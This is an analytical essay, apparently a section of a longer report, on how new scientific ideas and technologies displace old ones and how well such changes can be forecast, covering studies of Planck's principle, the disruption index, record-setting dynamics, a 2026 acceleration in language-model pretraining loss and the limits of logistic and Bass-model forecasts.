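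*Planck's Principle* (Hull, Tessner and Diamond, 1978) tested the principle on British scientists' acceptance of evolution in the decade after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Most of the scientists who converted had done so by 1869, and among them age made no difference to how soon. But the few who still held out after 1869 were almost ten years older, on average, than those who had accepted the theory. Planck's principle therefore describes the end of this adoption curve much better than the middle. Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities, gives the sample as 78 scientists and slightly overstates the result by reporting that age had no influence.

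Messeri's own study found that older scientists can even be the first to accept a new theory. He used the publications of 96 North American earth scientists to date their acceptance of plate tectonics, the theory that the earth's crust consists of large, slowly moving plates. In the early 1960s, most geologists still rejected the idea that continents move. The few who had accepted it by 1963 were on average 19 years further into their careers than those who had not. Persuasive evidence arrived in 1966 and 1967, and the age gap then narrowed and reversed. By the early 1970s the great majority had accepted the theory, far too quickly for retirements to explain the change.

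Messeri's explanation is that supporting an unpopular theory can damage a career, and that senior scientists are better able to take the risk. Once the theory is respectable, the risk disappears and younger scientists adopt it faster than older ones. Chemistry fits this pattern too. The first converts to Lavoisier's oxygen theory were middle-aged men with close ties to him, and younger chemists converted more readily than older ones only after 1785. A study that pools the early and late stages could therefore find no effect of age even if age mattered in both. All these theories were also eventually accepted, so the studies can't show how often senior scientists kept a good theory from spreading.

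Younger researchers do seem more receptive to new ideas in everyday research, which carries less risk. Packalen and Bhattacharya (2019), in *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, analysed the text of 20 million biomedical articles and found that younger researchers were more likely to build on new ideas. Papers with a young first author and an experienced last author, usually the head of the laboratory, were especially likely to do so. The age of the person proposing the idea also matters. According to *Old and Connected versus Young and Creative*, a study of biomedical research, close contacts adopt young innovators' ideas the most, while people further away in the network prefer those of mid-career innovators. A young researcher's idea might therefore catch on among close contacts but have trouble spreading further.

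Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news service, reports that a large study in *Science* found that older scientists produce fewer disruptive ideas. In *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, Steimer explains that they are better at linking previously unconnected work. An ageing field may therefore produce fewer ideas that challenge its paradigm, but this doesn't mean that its older members will resist such ideas when they appear.

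### After a leading scientist dies

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, took Samuelson's version almost literally. From a list of 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States, they identified the 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. They defined a subfield as the articles that a search algorithm ranked as most similar in content to one of the star's recent papers. They then compared the 3,076 subfields that had lost a star with 31,142 similar subfields whose star was still alive.

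| Papers in the subfield, excluding the star's own | Change after the death, relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|
| All | +5.2% (within the range of chance) |
| By the star's former co-authors | −20.7% |
| By everyone else | +8.6% |
| By everyone else, among the most-cited 1 percent of papers | +38% |

The new papers came mainly from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield, rather than from the star's established competitors. These newcomers worked on the subfield's central topics but drew on different and more recent literature. The effect grew in the years after the star's death.

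Only three of the 452 stars had sat on government grant panels in their last five years, and another three had edited journals, so few could have used such positions to keep outsiders away. Azoulay and colleagues think that a famous scientist's presence was enough to discourage outsiders. Papers by non-collaborators rose by 18 percent where the star's research funding had been above the median, compared with 1 percent where it had been below. The star's allies may also have kept people out. When many of the star's former co-authors sat on grant panels, there was no sign of an increase, although the estimate is imprecise.

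This is good evidence that individuals can hold back a subfield, because the timing of an early death has little to do with the state of the science, but it is weak evidence that paradigms are replaced this way. The subfields were tiny, averaging 76 papers at the time of the death, and an 8.6 percent increase means that outsiders wrote almost 22 papers where they would otherwise have written 20. The new work mostly existed alongside the old without displacing it. Azoulay and colleagues chose to study normal science because they believe that true paradigm shifts are rare and that anyone who resists one suffers for it. They also note that earlier tests gave little support to the idea that established scientists accept such shifts more slowly.

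### Machine learning after 2012

In the deep learning revolution, neural networks with many layers displaced older statistical methods in machine learning. The usual starting date is December 2012, when AlexNet, a network that had achieved a breakthrough result on a public image recognition test, appeared at a leading conference. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2026) covers 5,359 researchers who published at ICML or NeurIPS, the two main machine learning conferences, between 2003 and 2012, and tracks their papers there until 2022.

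Bao and colleagues used a language model to compare each researcher's papers in a given year with their earlier work. They called the similarity "persistence" and scored it from 0 to 100. After 2012, a ten-point increase in persistence was associated with 0.28 more papers a year, but a citation rank 1.8 percentile points lower among papers from the same conference and year. The difference in citation rank was small, and the full statistical model explained only about 3 percent of the variation in that rank.

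The penalty was close to zero from 2013 to 2015 and reached 2.8 percentile points by 2022. Although AlexNet's result was sudden, the rewards for leaving older work took years to appear in the citation record.

Prolific researchers and long-standing teams changed direction least. Each additional paper in the previous year was associated with a persistence score about 3.2 points higher. Previous citation success mattered much less, since a citation rank 50 percentile points higher was associated with less than one extra point. Productive researchers had a reason to stay put, because persistence continued to bring more papers, even when papers were weighted by citation rank. People who moved furthest gained citations per paper but published less. Most researchers compromised, and about 60 percent of the yearly scores after 2012 fell between 25 and 50.

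The persistence score measures only how far a person's work has moved from their own past work, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a researcher converted to deep learning. Someone who moved from one statistical method to another would score low, and a deep learning pioneer who carried on as before could score high. Researchers whose earlier work was already close to deep learning published more after 2012 and were, if anything, slightly more persistent.

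The study also provides little evidence of how much of the change came from new people. The number of cohort members publishing at the two conferences fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 791 in 2013 and 588 in 2015. Much of the first drop is probably an effect of the study's design rather than a mass departure, because the cohort by definition included everyone who published there in 2012 but nobody who first published there in 2013. To separate conversion from replacement, a researcher would have to classify every paper by method and count how many deep learning authors had previously used something else.

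The departures count against one version of Planck's principle, in which the stubborn leave and the flexible remain. Those who left tended to be junior and less productive, and researchers' persistence before 2013 did not predict whether they would leave. The older paradigm's most productive researchers mostly kept publishing, but the field gradually gave them less attention.

Deep learning's pioneers founded the ICLR conference in 2013, and it joined the top three within a few years. ICML and NeurIPS then increasingly covered similar topics. A forecaster who followed only these two older conferences would have seen the change late. This shift in what the conferences published may explain part of the citation penalty. Bao and colleagues attribute about a fifth of the penalty to the popularity of topics, but they can't separate reviewers' preferences from differences in quality.

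### The disruption index

Studies of single episodes can't show how often replacement happens across science, so researchers have turned to the disruption index, which Singh and colleagues used to compare early and late papers in a field. If i later papers cite only the new paper, j cite it along with at least one of its references, and k cite only its references, the score is

D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

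It runs from −1, when everyone who cites the new paper also cites its predecessors, to 1, when nobody cites the predecessors any more. Here are three invented cases:

| Case | Only the new paper (i) | Both (j) | Only its references (k) | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A paper that replaces earlier work | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0.40 |
| A paper that builds on earlier work | 20 | 60 | 20 | −0.40 |
| The first paper, with a famous textbook added to its references | 30 | 50 | 920 | −0.02 |

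The last row shows that one extra reference, to the textbook, can turn a disruptive paper into a slightly consolidating one. The paper's content and readers are the same as in the first row, but 30 of the 60 papers that had cited it alone also cite the textbook, and 900 papers on other subjects cite the textbook. If scientists cite more widely than they used to, average scores will fall even if new ideas replace old ones as often as before.

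*Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) reports that Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the double helix scores 0.96 on the index, while the 2001 draft of the human genome scores −0.005. It also reports a survey in which 20 scholars named papers that had either disrupted or developed their fields. The disruptive papers averaged 0.21, which is in the top 2 percent of all papers, and the developing ones averaged −0.01. This shows that the index can separate extreme cases, but not that it can rank the ordinary papers in between.

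Newig, Rose and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking scientific progress in the social sciences* that high scores may often reflect "pseudo-novelty or fragmentation". If a sociologist gives an old concept a new name and her followers cite her paper instead of the earlier ones, her paper could score 0.40, the same as the paper in the first row, although she has changed only the name. Two schools that ignore each other's literature would produce high scores for the same reason. Newig and colleagues expect this most in fields with little agreement on a paradigm, which is a problem for anyone using the index to find paradigm shifts.

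People also dispute the index's best-known result, a long decline in average disruptiveness. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies and reports that the large majority found a decline. Three of its five authors had written the 2023 paper that made the decline famous. Critics attribute the decline to papers with no recorded references, which automatically get high scores. Defenders of the result reply that a substantial decline remains in the critics' own data. Another study found almost no trend between 1995 and 2015 after adjusting for other factors, though the steepest fall had come earlier.

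Some of the 105 studies don't use citations, so reference lists can't explain the declines they found in car models, mobile phones and Japanese woodblock prints. But the first phones in a database may look original because the database contains no earlier ones, just as early papers in a young archive do. The exceptions are useful for forecasting because they show the decline is not uniform. One study found rising disruptiveness in AI research after 2014, soon after deep learning took off, although another found a decline in AI patents over the past two decades.

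### Displaced ideas and abandoned ideas

Two recent studies seem to give opposite accounts of how science changes. In *Debunking revolutionary paradigm shifts*, Krauss (2024) examined more than 750 major discoveries, including all those that won Nobel Prizes, and found that scientists had abandoned only 1 percent of them, or about eight. Scientists had not completely abandoned any major method, such as chromatography, or major field, such as chemistry. Krauss concluded that science is mainly cumulative. Li and colleagues analysed 49 million works and concluded that nearly all breakthroughs displaced dominant ideas in their fields.

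The claim about breakthroughs rests on the ten papers that scholars named most often in the survey, not on the 49 million works. Li and colleagues used those works mainly to test whether papers that cite unusual combinations of journals are more disruptive, and found that they are less so. The survey asked for papers that "disrupt" science, defined as advances beyond previous theories, methods or findings, so it is hardly surprising that the ten had displaced something.

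The larger data offer some indirect support. Among highly disruptive and well-cited papers, 52 percent shared a field with their most-cited reference, compared with 1.4 percent if fields were matched at random. Li and colleagues take this to mean that new ideas replace old ones that did the same job, but papers of every kind tend to cite their own field, so the comparison with random matching is weak evidence. A better sign is that, among papers with positive scores, the more disruptive ones were also closer in topic to their most-cited reference. The most disruptive papers scored about 20 percentile points higher on similarity than the least disruptive, or 5 points higher after Li and colleagues adjusted for field, age and citations.

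Most of the disagreement between the two studies is about definitions. Krauss counts a paradigm shift only if scientists completely abandon something, whereas Li and colleagues count a displacement when a new idea takes an old one's central place. If a field has had five leading theories in a row, and the first four are still useful for some problems, Krauss would count no abandoned theories and Li and colleagues would count four displacements. Recurrent neural networks, which fell from 43 percent of papers to 7 percent in one count, were displaced but not abandoned.

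Krauss's standard is also stricter than Kuhn's. Chemists kept their field and their laboratory balances when they gave up phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly released, so the chemical revolution would not count as a revolution by Krauss's measures of fields and methods. His list of discoveries has another bias, because prizes go to ideas that scientists have already accepted. To learn how often scientists abandon leading theories, someone would have to list the theories that scientists believed in 1800 or 1900, including those that nobody now calls a discovery, and see what became of them.

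The two studies' findings are closer than their titles suggest. Li and colleagues found that the share of papers with a positive disruption score fell from about 50 percent in 1965 to under 20 percent in 2020, so by their measure more than four in five papers from 2020 do not displace their predecessors. The number of extremely disruptive papers stayed roughly constant while the literature grew. Krauss's record suggests that a widely used method will still have users in 20 years, but it gives almost no indication of whether the method will still lead its field.

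Neither study gives a good estimate of how long replacement takes. Li and colleagues report that new theories displace old ones faster than new methods do. For example, Alan Turing's account of computation appeared a year after Alonzo Church's, whereas a mathematical model of "small-world" networks came three decades after the social experiment it displaced. But these are gaps between publication dates, which can be much longer or shorter than the time replacement takes. A rival published one year after an established method, for instance, could take 30 years to replace it.

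### New ideas in very large fields

The size of a field may determine whether a new idea gets any attention. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, studied 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They found that in fields where scientists publish very many papers a year, the most-cited works tend to remain the most cited. It is hard to get new papers published, read and cited unless they refer to works that are already famous. Chu and Evans conclude that a new paper in such a field cannot gain the whole field's attention "through gradual processes of diffusion".

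Limited reading time would produce this effect. If every researcher wrote one paper a year and read 100, an average paper would reach 100 readers regardless of the field's size. That is 10 percent of a field of 1,000 people but only 0.1 percent of a field of 100,000, where few of those readers would meet anyone else who had read the paper.

Whether this stops an idea depends on how the idea spreads. A larger field would only delay simple contagion. If adoption starts with the same number of people and grows at an initial rate of 0.8 a year, making the field 100 times as large adds ln(100)/0.8, or about 5.8 years. If people adopt only when a certain share of the field has done so, the same 100 enthusiasts may never be enough. In the Bornholdt model, where an idea's persuasiveness depends on its share of the community, a takeover would need about 100 times as many rounds. Chu and Evans's result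 is therefore easier to explain with thresholds than with contagion.

Their evidence comes from citations, though, and scientists may keep citing famous papers out of habit after changing how they work, as exoplanet researchers did. Machine learning also shows that a large and growing field can change its paradigm. Deep learning had two advantages that most new ideas lack. AlexNet won a public test whose results anyone could see, and soon afterwards deep learning had its own conference, where its supporters were a majority from the first day. In a very large field, a forecaster should look for advantages like these, because an idea without them may stay below 1 percent for years, however good it is.

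## Performance records: steady improvement or jumps

Management textbooks also use an S-curve to show how well a technology works. In the version the consultant Richard Foster popularised in the 1980s, performance rises slowly because engineers are still learning what fails, then rises quickly, then levels off as the technology nears its limits. Many managers came to expect a new technology to start worse than the old one, overtake it once and settle at a higher level.

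Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tested this expectation in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), using the performance histories of 14 technologies in four markets, including desktop printers and computer memory. Performance tended to stay level for a long time, improve sharply and level off again, which contradicted the single S-curve. The performance curves of some rival technologies crossed more than once, and others never crossed. A manager who mistook the first plateau for a technology's limit could have abandoned it before its biggest improvements. In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (2012), Sood, James and colleagues turned this pattern into a forecasting model called Step And Wait, an alternative to rules of steady growth such as Moore's law.

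### How large is a jump?

In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), the research group AI Impacts measured the size of each jump by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. It found ten events that were clearly worth more than 100 years of earlier progress on at least one measure, and 53 that were smaller or less certain. One of the ten was the 1987 discovery of a superconductor, a material that carries electricity without resistance, which worked at a much higher temperature than any before it. AI Impacts estimated this jump at about 140 years.

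The number of years of progress a jump represents depends heavily on how one extends the earlier trend. Suppose a measure stands at 100 and is rising by 5 a year when a new design takes it to 1,000. Reaching 1,000 would have taken 180 years if progress had continued at 5 points a year, but 47 years at 5 percent a year, well short of the 100-year mark.

The ten events show that very large jumps happen, but not how often. AI Impacts found many of its cases by looking where people already suspected a jump, so dividing ten by the number of trends examined doesn't give the odds for an ordinary technology.

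### Records in nine fields

In a much larger study, *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) counted every record instead of hand-picking events. They collected 6.8 million solutions to about 6,700 tasks and identified each solution that beat all previous ones for the same task.

| Field | Tasks | Average attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
| Superconducting materials | 33 | 1,169 |
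| Protein structures | 3,644 | 39 |
| Artificial intelligence | 385 | 27 |
| Biomedical computing contests | 70 | 222 |
| Data science contests on Kaggle | 2,067 | 2,802 |
| Data science contests on TopCoder | 414 | 456 |
| Programming contests | 19 | 2,417 |
| Formula 1 circuits | 41 | 14,368 |
| Wheel-building experiments | 56 | 25 |

Kaggle, a website that hosts contests, supplied 85 percent of the attempts, but Yin and Wang analysed each field separately and found the same three patterns in all nine. Waits between records varied enormously, and most attempts fell within a few long waits. Records became rarer as attempts accumulated, but more slowly than they would by pure luck. Records also clustered, so a task that had gone a long time without a new record usually went a long time more before the next one.

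The first pattern is weak evidence of anything, because a series of records is a staircase by construction. The best result so far can never fall, and it stays level until somebody beats it. Suppose every attempt is a random draw from the same lottery. The hundredth attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of being the best so far, since each of the hundred is equally likely to be the best. After n attempts, the chance of no record in the next w is

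n / (n + w)

After 100 attempts, there is a 50 percent chance that the next 100 produce no record and a 10 percent chance that the next 900 produce none. Long plateaus therefore appear even without learning or a revolution. The same caution applies to the plateaus Sood and Tellis report, as far as they track the best product to date.

The other two patterns are more informative because the lottery does not produce them. In the lottery, 1,000 attempts produce an average of 7.5 records and 10,000 attempts produce 9.8, or 1.3 times as many. If each attempt had a constant chance of setting a record, the number would rise tenfold. The real number of records rose faster than in the lottery, but less than proportionally with attempts. In a lottery, the time since the last record also would not help predict the time until the next.

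Some fields have too few attempts to show much on their own. For example, an AI task with 27 attempts can't have a run of 1,000 attempts without a new record.

### Why the near future is easier to predict than the far future

Yin and Wang explain the patterns with a model of two kinds of attempt. In a fresh start, engineers designing a racing car, for example, redesign every part at once. In a refinement, they take the best existing car and try new versions of a single part until they find a better one, then move on to the next part.

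Refinement produces the clusters. When engineers turn to a new part, a better version is easy to find, so one record tends to lead quickly to another. If they have already failed 1,000 times with a part, the existing version is probably very good, and the chance that the next attempt beats it is only about 1 in 1,000. Leaving fresh starts aside, if Q attempts have passed since the last record, the chance that the next w bring none is roughly

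Q / (Q + w)

So after a run of attempts without a record, it takes as many attempts again to reach an even chance of a new one, which means 10 more after 10 and 1,000 more after 1,000. A long wait never means that a record is due, whereas a revolution can be due in Sterman and Wittenberg's simulation.

The recent pace of new records is a good guide to the next few attempts, but it is less useful over long periods, because a lucky early record makes further records more likely and the effects of luck accumulate. If records were independent, the number set on a task expected to produce 100 would have a standard deviation of at most 10. But in Yin and Wang's data, the standard deviation grew roughly in proportion to the average. If it were half the average, 50 records and 150 would both be unremarkable. In the model, going from 1,000 attempts to a million reduces the standard deviation relative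 to the average by only 29 percent, compared with 97 percent if each attempt had an independent, constant chance of success.

Differences between tasks could produce the same clustering without any memory. Suppose each attempt has a 10 percent chance of setting a record in half of all tasks and a 1 percent chance in the other half. The average wait is 55 attempts at first. If a task then goes 20 attempts without a record, it is probably one of the hard ones, and the expected wait rises to another 88 attempts. The forecaster would still be right to expect a longer wait, but only because the task is probably hard, and engineers would gain nothing by moving on to a new part.

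A rule change in the programming contests provides better evidence for the model. In the early contests everyone could see the leading solution, while later ones hid it for the first two days. Contestants set about 2.3 times as many records when the leading solution was visible as they did in periods of the same length when it was hidden. This fits the idea that most progress comes from refining the best existing solution, although there were only 19 contests.

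Performance records also give limited evidence about paradigms. In Yin and Wang's model, the general pattern is the same whether 10 or 90 percent of attempts are refinements. If refinements and fresh starts are equally common, their formula gives about 72 records from refinements and three from fresh starts in 1,000 attempts. The formula is only a rough guide at that size, but a new record would nearly always come from a refinement. Yin and Wang also count any gain as one record, whether it is a hundredth of a percent or a doubling, so their staircase pattern shows when progress happens but not how large each step is.

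They measure time in attempts, which is a poor substitute for calendar time. A run of 1,000 attempts without a record lasts ten years if a field makes 100 attempts a year, but one year if it makes 1,000. Progress can therefore slow per attempt but stay steady per year. In the lottery, each doubling of total attempts adds about 0.7 of a record on average, so a field whose total doubles every year would keep setting records at the same yearly rate. To convert a forecast from attempts to dates, a forecaster must also predict how many people will work on the problem.

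### Advances measured in years

In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) assembled 1.74 million records of electronic components from two distributors' catalogues and chose 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips, for close study. For each calendar year, they took the value that only the best 1 percent of products reached. They defined the frontier as the highest such value so far and counted a rise of more than about 26 percent between observations as an advance.

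Advances in consecutive years counted as one episode. Of 63 episodes, 49 (77.8 percent) lasted one observed year. In three-year windows that began with an advance, the first year accounted for an average of 79.3 percent of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

These figures rule out equal yearly gains, which would put a third of the improvement in the first year. They don't show that progress is more concentrated than chance would produce. Suppose a capability has a one-in-four chance each year of improving by 30 percent. Three quarters of its episodes would last one year, and the first year would supply, on average, 77 percent of the gain in a window. In a larger set of 204 capabilities, advances occurred in only 11 percent of yearly observations. At that rate, chance alone would make both shares 89 percent.

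Much of this comes from starting each window with an advance. If M'Hamdi and Jeong had taken every three-year window that contained a lone advance, the advance would have come first in only about a third of them. Their cut-off also hides steady improvement. A capability that improved by 20 percent every year for ten years would become six times as good without any year counting as an advance. However, the share of single-year episodes stayed above 72 percent when they lowered the cut-off to 12 percent. Gaps in the data are also a problem, because a gain that built up over several missing years would appear in a single year. M'Hamdi and Jeong acknowledge most of these problems and say that evidence for a punctuated mechanism would require comparison with models of smooth progress and of rare random events.

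A simple model used four facts about the frontier's own history to predict which of the 204 capabilities would advance in a given year. A second model added 20 market indicators, such as the mix of products on offer and the competition between manufacturers. Each model's score was how often it ranked a case with an advance above a case without one. The extra information made the ranking worse in 15 of 19 test years and lowered the score by an average of 4.2 percentage points. It also made the model overconfident. When the second model gave a chance of 30 to 40 percent, an advance followed only 10 percent of the time.

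The catalogues contained no prices or sales, so this doesn't show that markets have no bearing on technical progress. Some of the early models were also fitted to as few as 55 observations, and with so little data, 20 extra variables can easily cause overfitting. Anyone who hopes to foresee a breakthrough by tracking many products will probably need better data.

M'Hamdi and Jeong's data give little evidence that the chance of an advance depends on how much calendar time has passed since the last one. Advances seemed less likely the longer a capability had gone without one, which agrees with Yin and Wang, but this relationship disappeared once M'Hamdi and Jeong allowed for slow changes in the rate of advances.

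### A trend break in 2026

A performance record can also change slope without jumping. In November 2026 the AI company OpenAI published a measurement it had kept private, the pretraining loss of its language models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token, so lower is better (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that progress on this measure is key to understanding the advance of AI.

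overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code. A later model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics had a loss of about 0.76. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 percent for the correct token.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two connected straight lines to data on pretraining loss. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Nine months at the new rate lowers the loss as much as 5.3 years at the old one.

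That is a large change in slope, but the exact multiple is uncertain. METR later gave a range of four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). OpenAI's record covers only 13 models, and curves other than two straight lines might also fit it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, which studies other measures of AI progress, lists seven kinds of curve to compare, including several that accelerate without a break.

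The measurement might exaggerate the change. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a new way of dividing text into tokens, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. Suppose a passage has a total loss of 900 over 1,000 tokens, or 0.90 per token. If the new system divides the same passage into 900 tokens, an equally good model has a loss of 1.00 per token. Without a correction, the switch would hide progress before 2026 and make the later fall look steeper.

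Delayed work could also explain the break. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its spring 2026 model then combined two years of research. If so, the flat years and the steep months are parts of one slower trend. Over four years that end with nine months at the new rate, METR's lines fall by an average of 0.047 a year, less than a third of the recent speed. A forecaster who extended the recent slope would wrongly assume that the gains from the backlog would continue.

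The record published by Anthropic, a rival company, gives this explanation some support. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. METR considers the change less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different test data, so nobody can compare the slopes directly. A general acceleration and a backlog at OpenAI could both be real.

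Whether AI progress jumped depends on the measure. According to Techkoll, two indexes that combine many tests of model capabilities show no break at the corresponding time. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches models to solve problems and write code. For example, Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

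The loss must flatten eventually, because no model can predict every token in a program, but nobody knows at what level it will flatten. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that Pachocki's post names this unknown floor as a problem. The unknown ceiling of an adoption curve poses the same difficulty.

### Better performance without new users

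Typical electronic components can also lag far behind the best. For the median capability among those M'Hamdi and Jeong studied closely, only 1.46 percent of catalogue entries came within 25 percent of the frontier. In the larger set, the gap between the best and typical products widened in 179 of 204 cases. Catalogue entries don't measure sales, but manufacturers evidently keep offering ordinary parts long after much better ones exist.

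One reason is that many buyers don't need the best. Another is the cost of switching, which M'Hamdi and Jeong describe with a simple formula that they have not yet tested on data. An improvement is worth adopting only if it is larger than

(ρ + δ) C / w

where C is the one-off cost of switching, w is the yearly value of each unit of improvement, ρ is the discount rate, and δ is the rate at which the advantage fades. For equipment makers, C includes a share of the cost of redesigning the product. A redesign that costs $50,000 adds 50 cents to each of 100,000 devices but $50 to each of 1,000, so the same new chip can suit one firm and ruin another.

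The ecosystem in which a technology has to work may also delay its spread. Knowledge at Wharton's *What Makes Emerging Technologies Click* describes research by Rahul Kapoor and Ron Adner, who looked to these ecosystems to explain why some clever technologies quickly replace their rivals while others take decades. For example, a more accurate method for reading medical scans is of little use to a hospital whose scanners produce files the method can't read.

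A small improvement can cause rapid adoption, as in Loch and Huberman's model, but even a large one may have no effect if most potential users are far from the break-even point. Suppose a new method takes a researcher 300 hours to learn, and each extra point of accuracy saves her 20 hours a year. If ρ + δ is 0.2, she should switch for a gain of more than 3 points. If methods go out of date so quickly that ρ + δ is 0.5, she needs more than 7.5 points, so a jump of 5 isn't enough. Rapid progress can therefore slow adoption, because people expect whatever they learn now to be obsolete soon.

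## Tests of forecasts made from early data

Forecasters usually want to know how far a new method will spread when they have only the first few years of adoption data. From those data they can estimate fairly well how fast adoption is growing, but they can tell very little about its ceiling.

Suppose two methods each start with one user and follow logistic curves with an initial growth rate of 0.5 a year. One has a ceiling of 100 users and the other 1,000.

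| Year | Users if the ceiling is 100 | Users if the ceiling is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| 8 | 36 | 52 |
| 12 | 80 | 288 |
| 20 | 100 | 957 |

After four years, both methods have about seven users. That is 7 percent of one ceiling and less than 1 percent of the other, so neither ceiling has slowed growth much. The forecaster also has to estimate the growth rate from the same few points. If the rate were 0.515 instead of 0.5, the method with the lower ceiling would match the other's 7.3 users in year 4. A forecaster whose estimate of the growth rate is off by 3 percent can therefore miss a tenfold difference in the ceiling.

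### Errors in logistic and Bass forecasts

Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, measured this uncertainty by fitting about 35,000 curves to simulated data. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, restates their finding that if the data cover about half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to within 10 percent, the estimated ceiling is accurate to within 20 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

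That is encouraging, but the rule is hard to use because nobody can tell that the data cover half of the curve without already knowing the ceiling. Modis also warns that fitting programs are biased towards low ceilings, so a method that seems to be halfway to its ceiling may be only a third of the way there. He compensates by fitting the curve several times with different weights on the data and keeping the highest ceiling that seems reasonable, which relies heavily on judgement. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18 percent too low ten years later. Modis correctly replied to critics that this was within the expected error of 20 percent, but a single forecast that falls just inside that range is not much of a success.

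The choice of what to count can matter even more. Modis fitted S-curves to Microsoft's quarterly revenue and to its cumulative revenue, and got very different forecasts. He preferred the cumulative version and thought that Microsoft's niche might be half full in 2007, which would have put quarterly revenue near its peak. Quarterly revenue has since grown several times over. Modis had made an exception for a change so large that Microsoft became a different "species". Its move into cloud computing may qualify, but such an exception makes a forecast very hard to refute.

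The Bass model has similar problems. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, re-estimated it for 12 innovations using progressively more of each record. On average, when observed adoption rose by 10 percent, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5 percent, the imitation coefficient q fell by 10 percent, and the constant influence p rose by 15 percent. At that rate, an early estimate of 1,000 eventual adopters would grow to about 1,430 by the time adoption doubled. The estimated ceiling was often close to the number of adopters so far, so the model tended to predict that growth was about to end.

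This happened even when the model was correct. Van den Bulte and Lilien simulated data from the Bass model and found that, under realistic conditions, the usual method could underestimate the ceiling by 20 percent and overestimate q by 30 percent. The bias was worse when the data were noisy, observations were few or adoption was still far from its ceiling. In a test on six innovations, more flexible models with extra parameters produced estimates that drifted more, much as extra market indicators worsened the forecasts of component advances.

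In *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, Bemmaor and Lee (2002) found that estimates can drift in opposite directions depending on how lopsided the adoption curve is, so a forecaster can't simply add 20 percent to every estimated ceiling.

### How much data a ceiling needs

Baek, Farias and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model*, proved that better statistics cannot remove this problem. They considered estimates that are right on average and use only the adoption record. Even if the forecaster knows the strength of imitation exactly, the expected squared error, as a fraction of the squared ceiling, is at least proportional to

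N² / m³

where N is the ceiling and m is the number of adoptions so far. The error is therefore large until m reaches roughly N to the power 2/3. For a ceiling of a million, that is about 10,000 adoptions.

When imitation drives adoption, early growth is exponential, so in a population of N, reaching N to the power 2/3 adopters takes about two thirds of the time needed to reach the peak of new adoption. In a population of a million, that is ten thousand adopters, or only 1 percent.

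Small populations need to be much further along. Baek and colleagues' formula gives roughly these minimum standard errors for the estimated ceiling:

| Share of the ceiling reached | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 170% | 52% | 16% |
| 50% | 30% | 9% | 3% |

In a specialist community of 100, a forecaster at the halfway point could easily estimate a ceiling of 70 or 130, even if the model were exactly right. With 20 adopters, the estimate would be almost worthless.

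Baek and colleagues also tested the related model of epidemics on US flu season records. Two thirds of the way to the peak, about half of the forecasts of its size were wrong by more than 50 percent, and about 40 percent were still that wrong when the peak arrived. Most of the error came from not knowing the effective population size. When the researchers supplied that number, estimated from the complete season, almost 90 percent of the forecasts at the two-thirds mark were within 50 percent of the actual peak.

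### When slower growth does not mean a peak

Growth can slow sharply even when no ceiling is near, though forecasters often take slowing as a sign of one. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, show this with a model of the first wave of COVID-19 in Spain. In their model, a lockdown removes people from circulation, but some of them return. Growth slows whether or not the lockdown is strict enough to stop the epidemic. With typical values from their fit, daily growth falls from about 50 percent to about 2 percent, and the epidemic then keeps growing until it starts to run out of people to infect.

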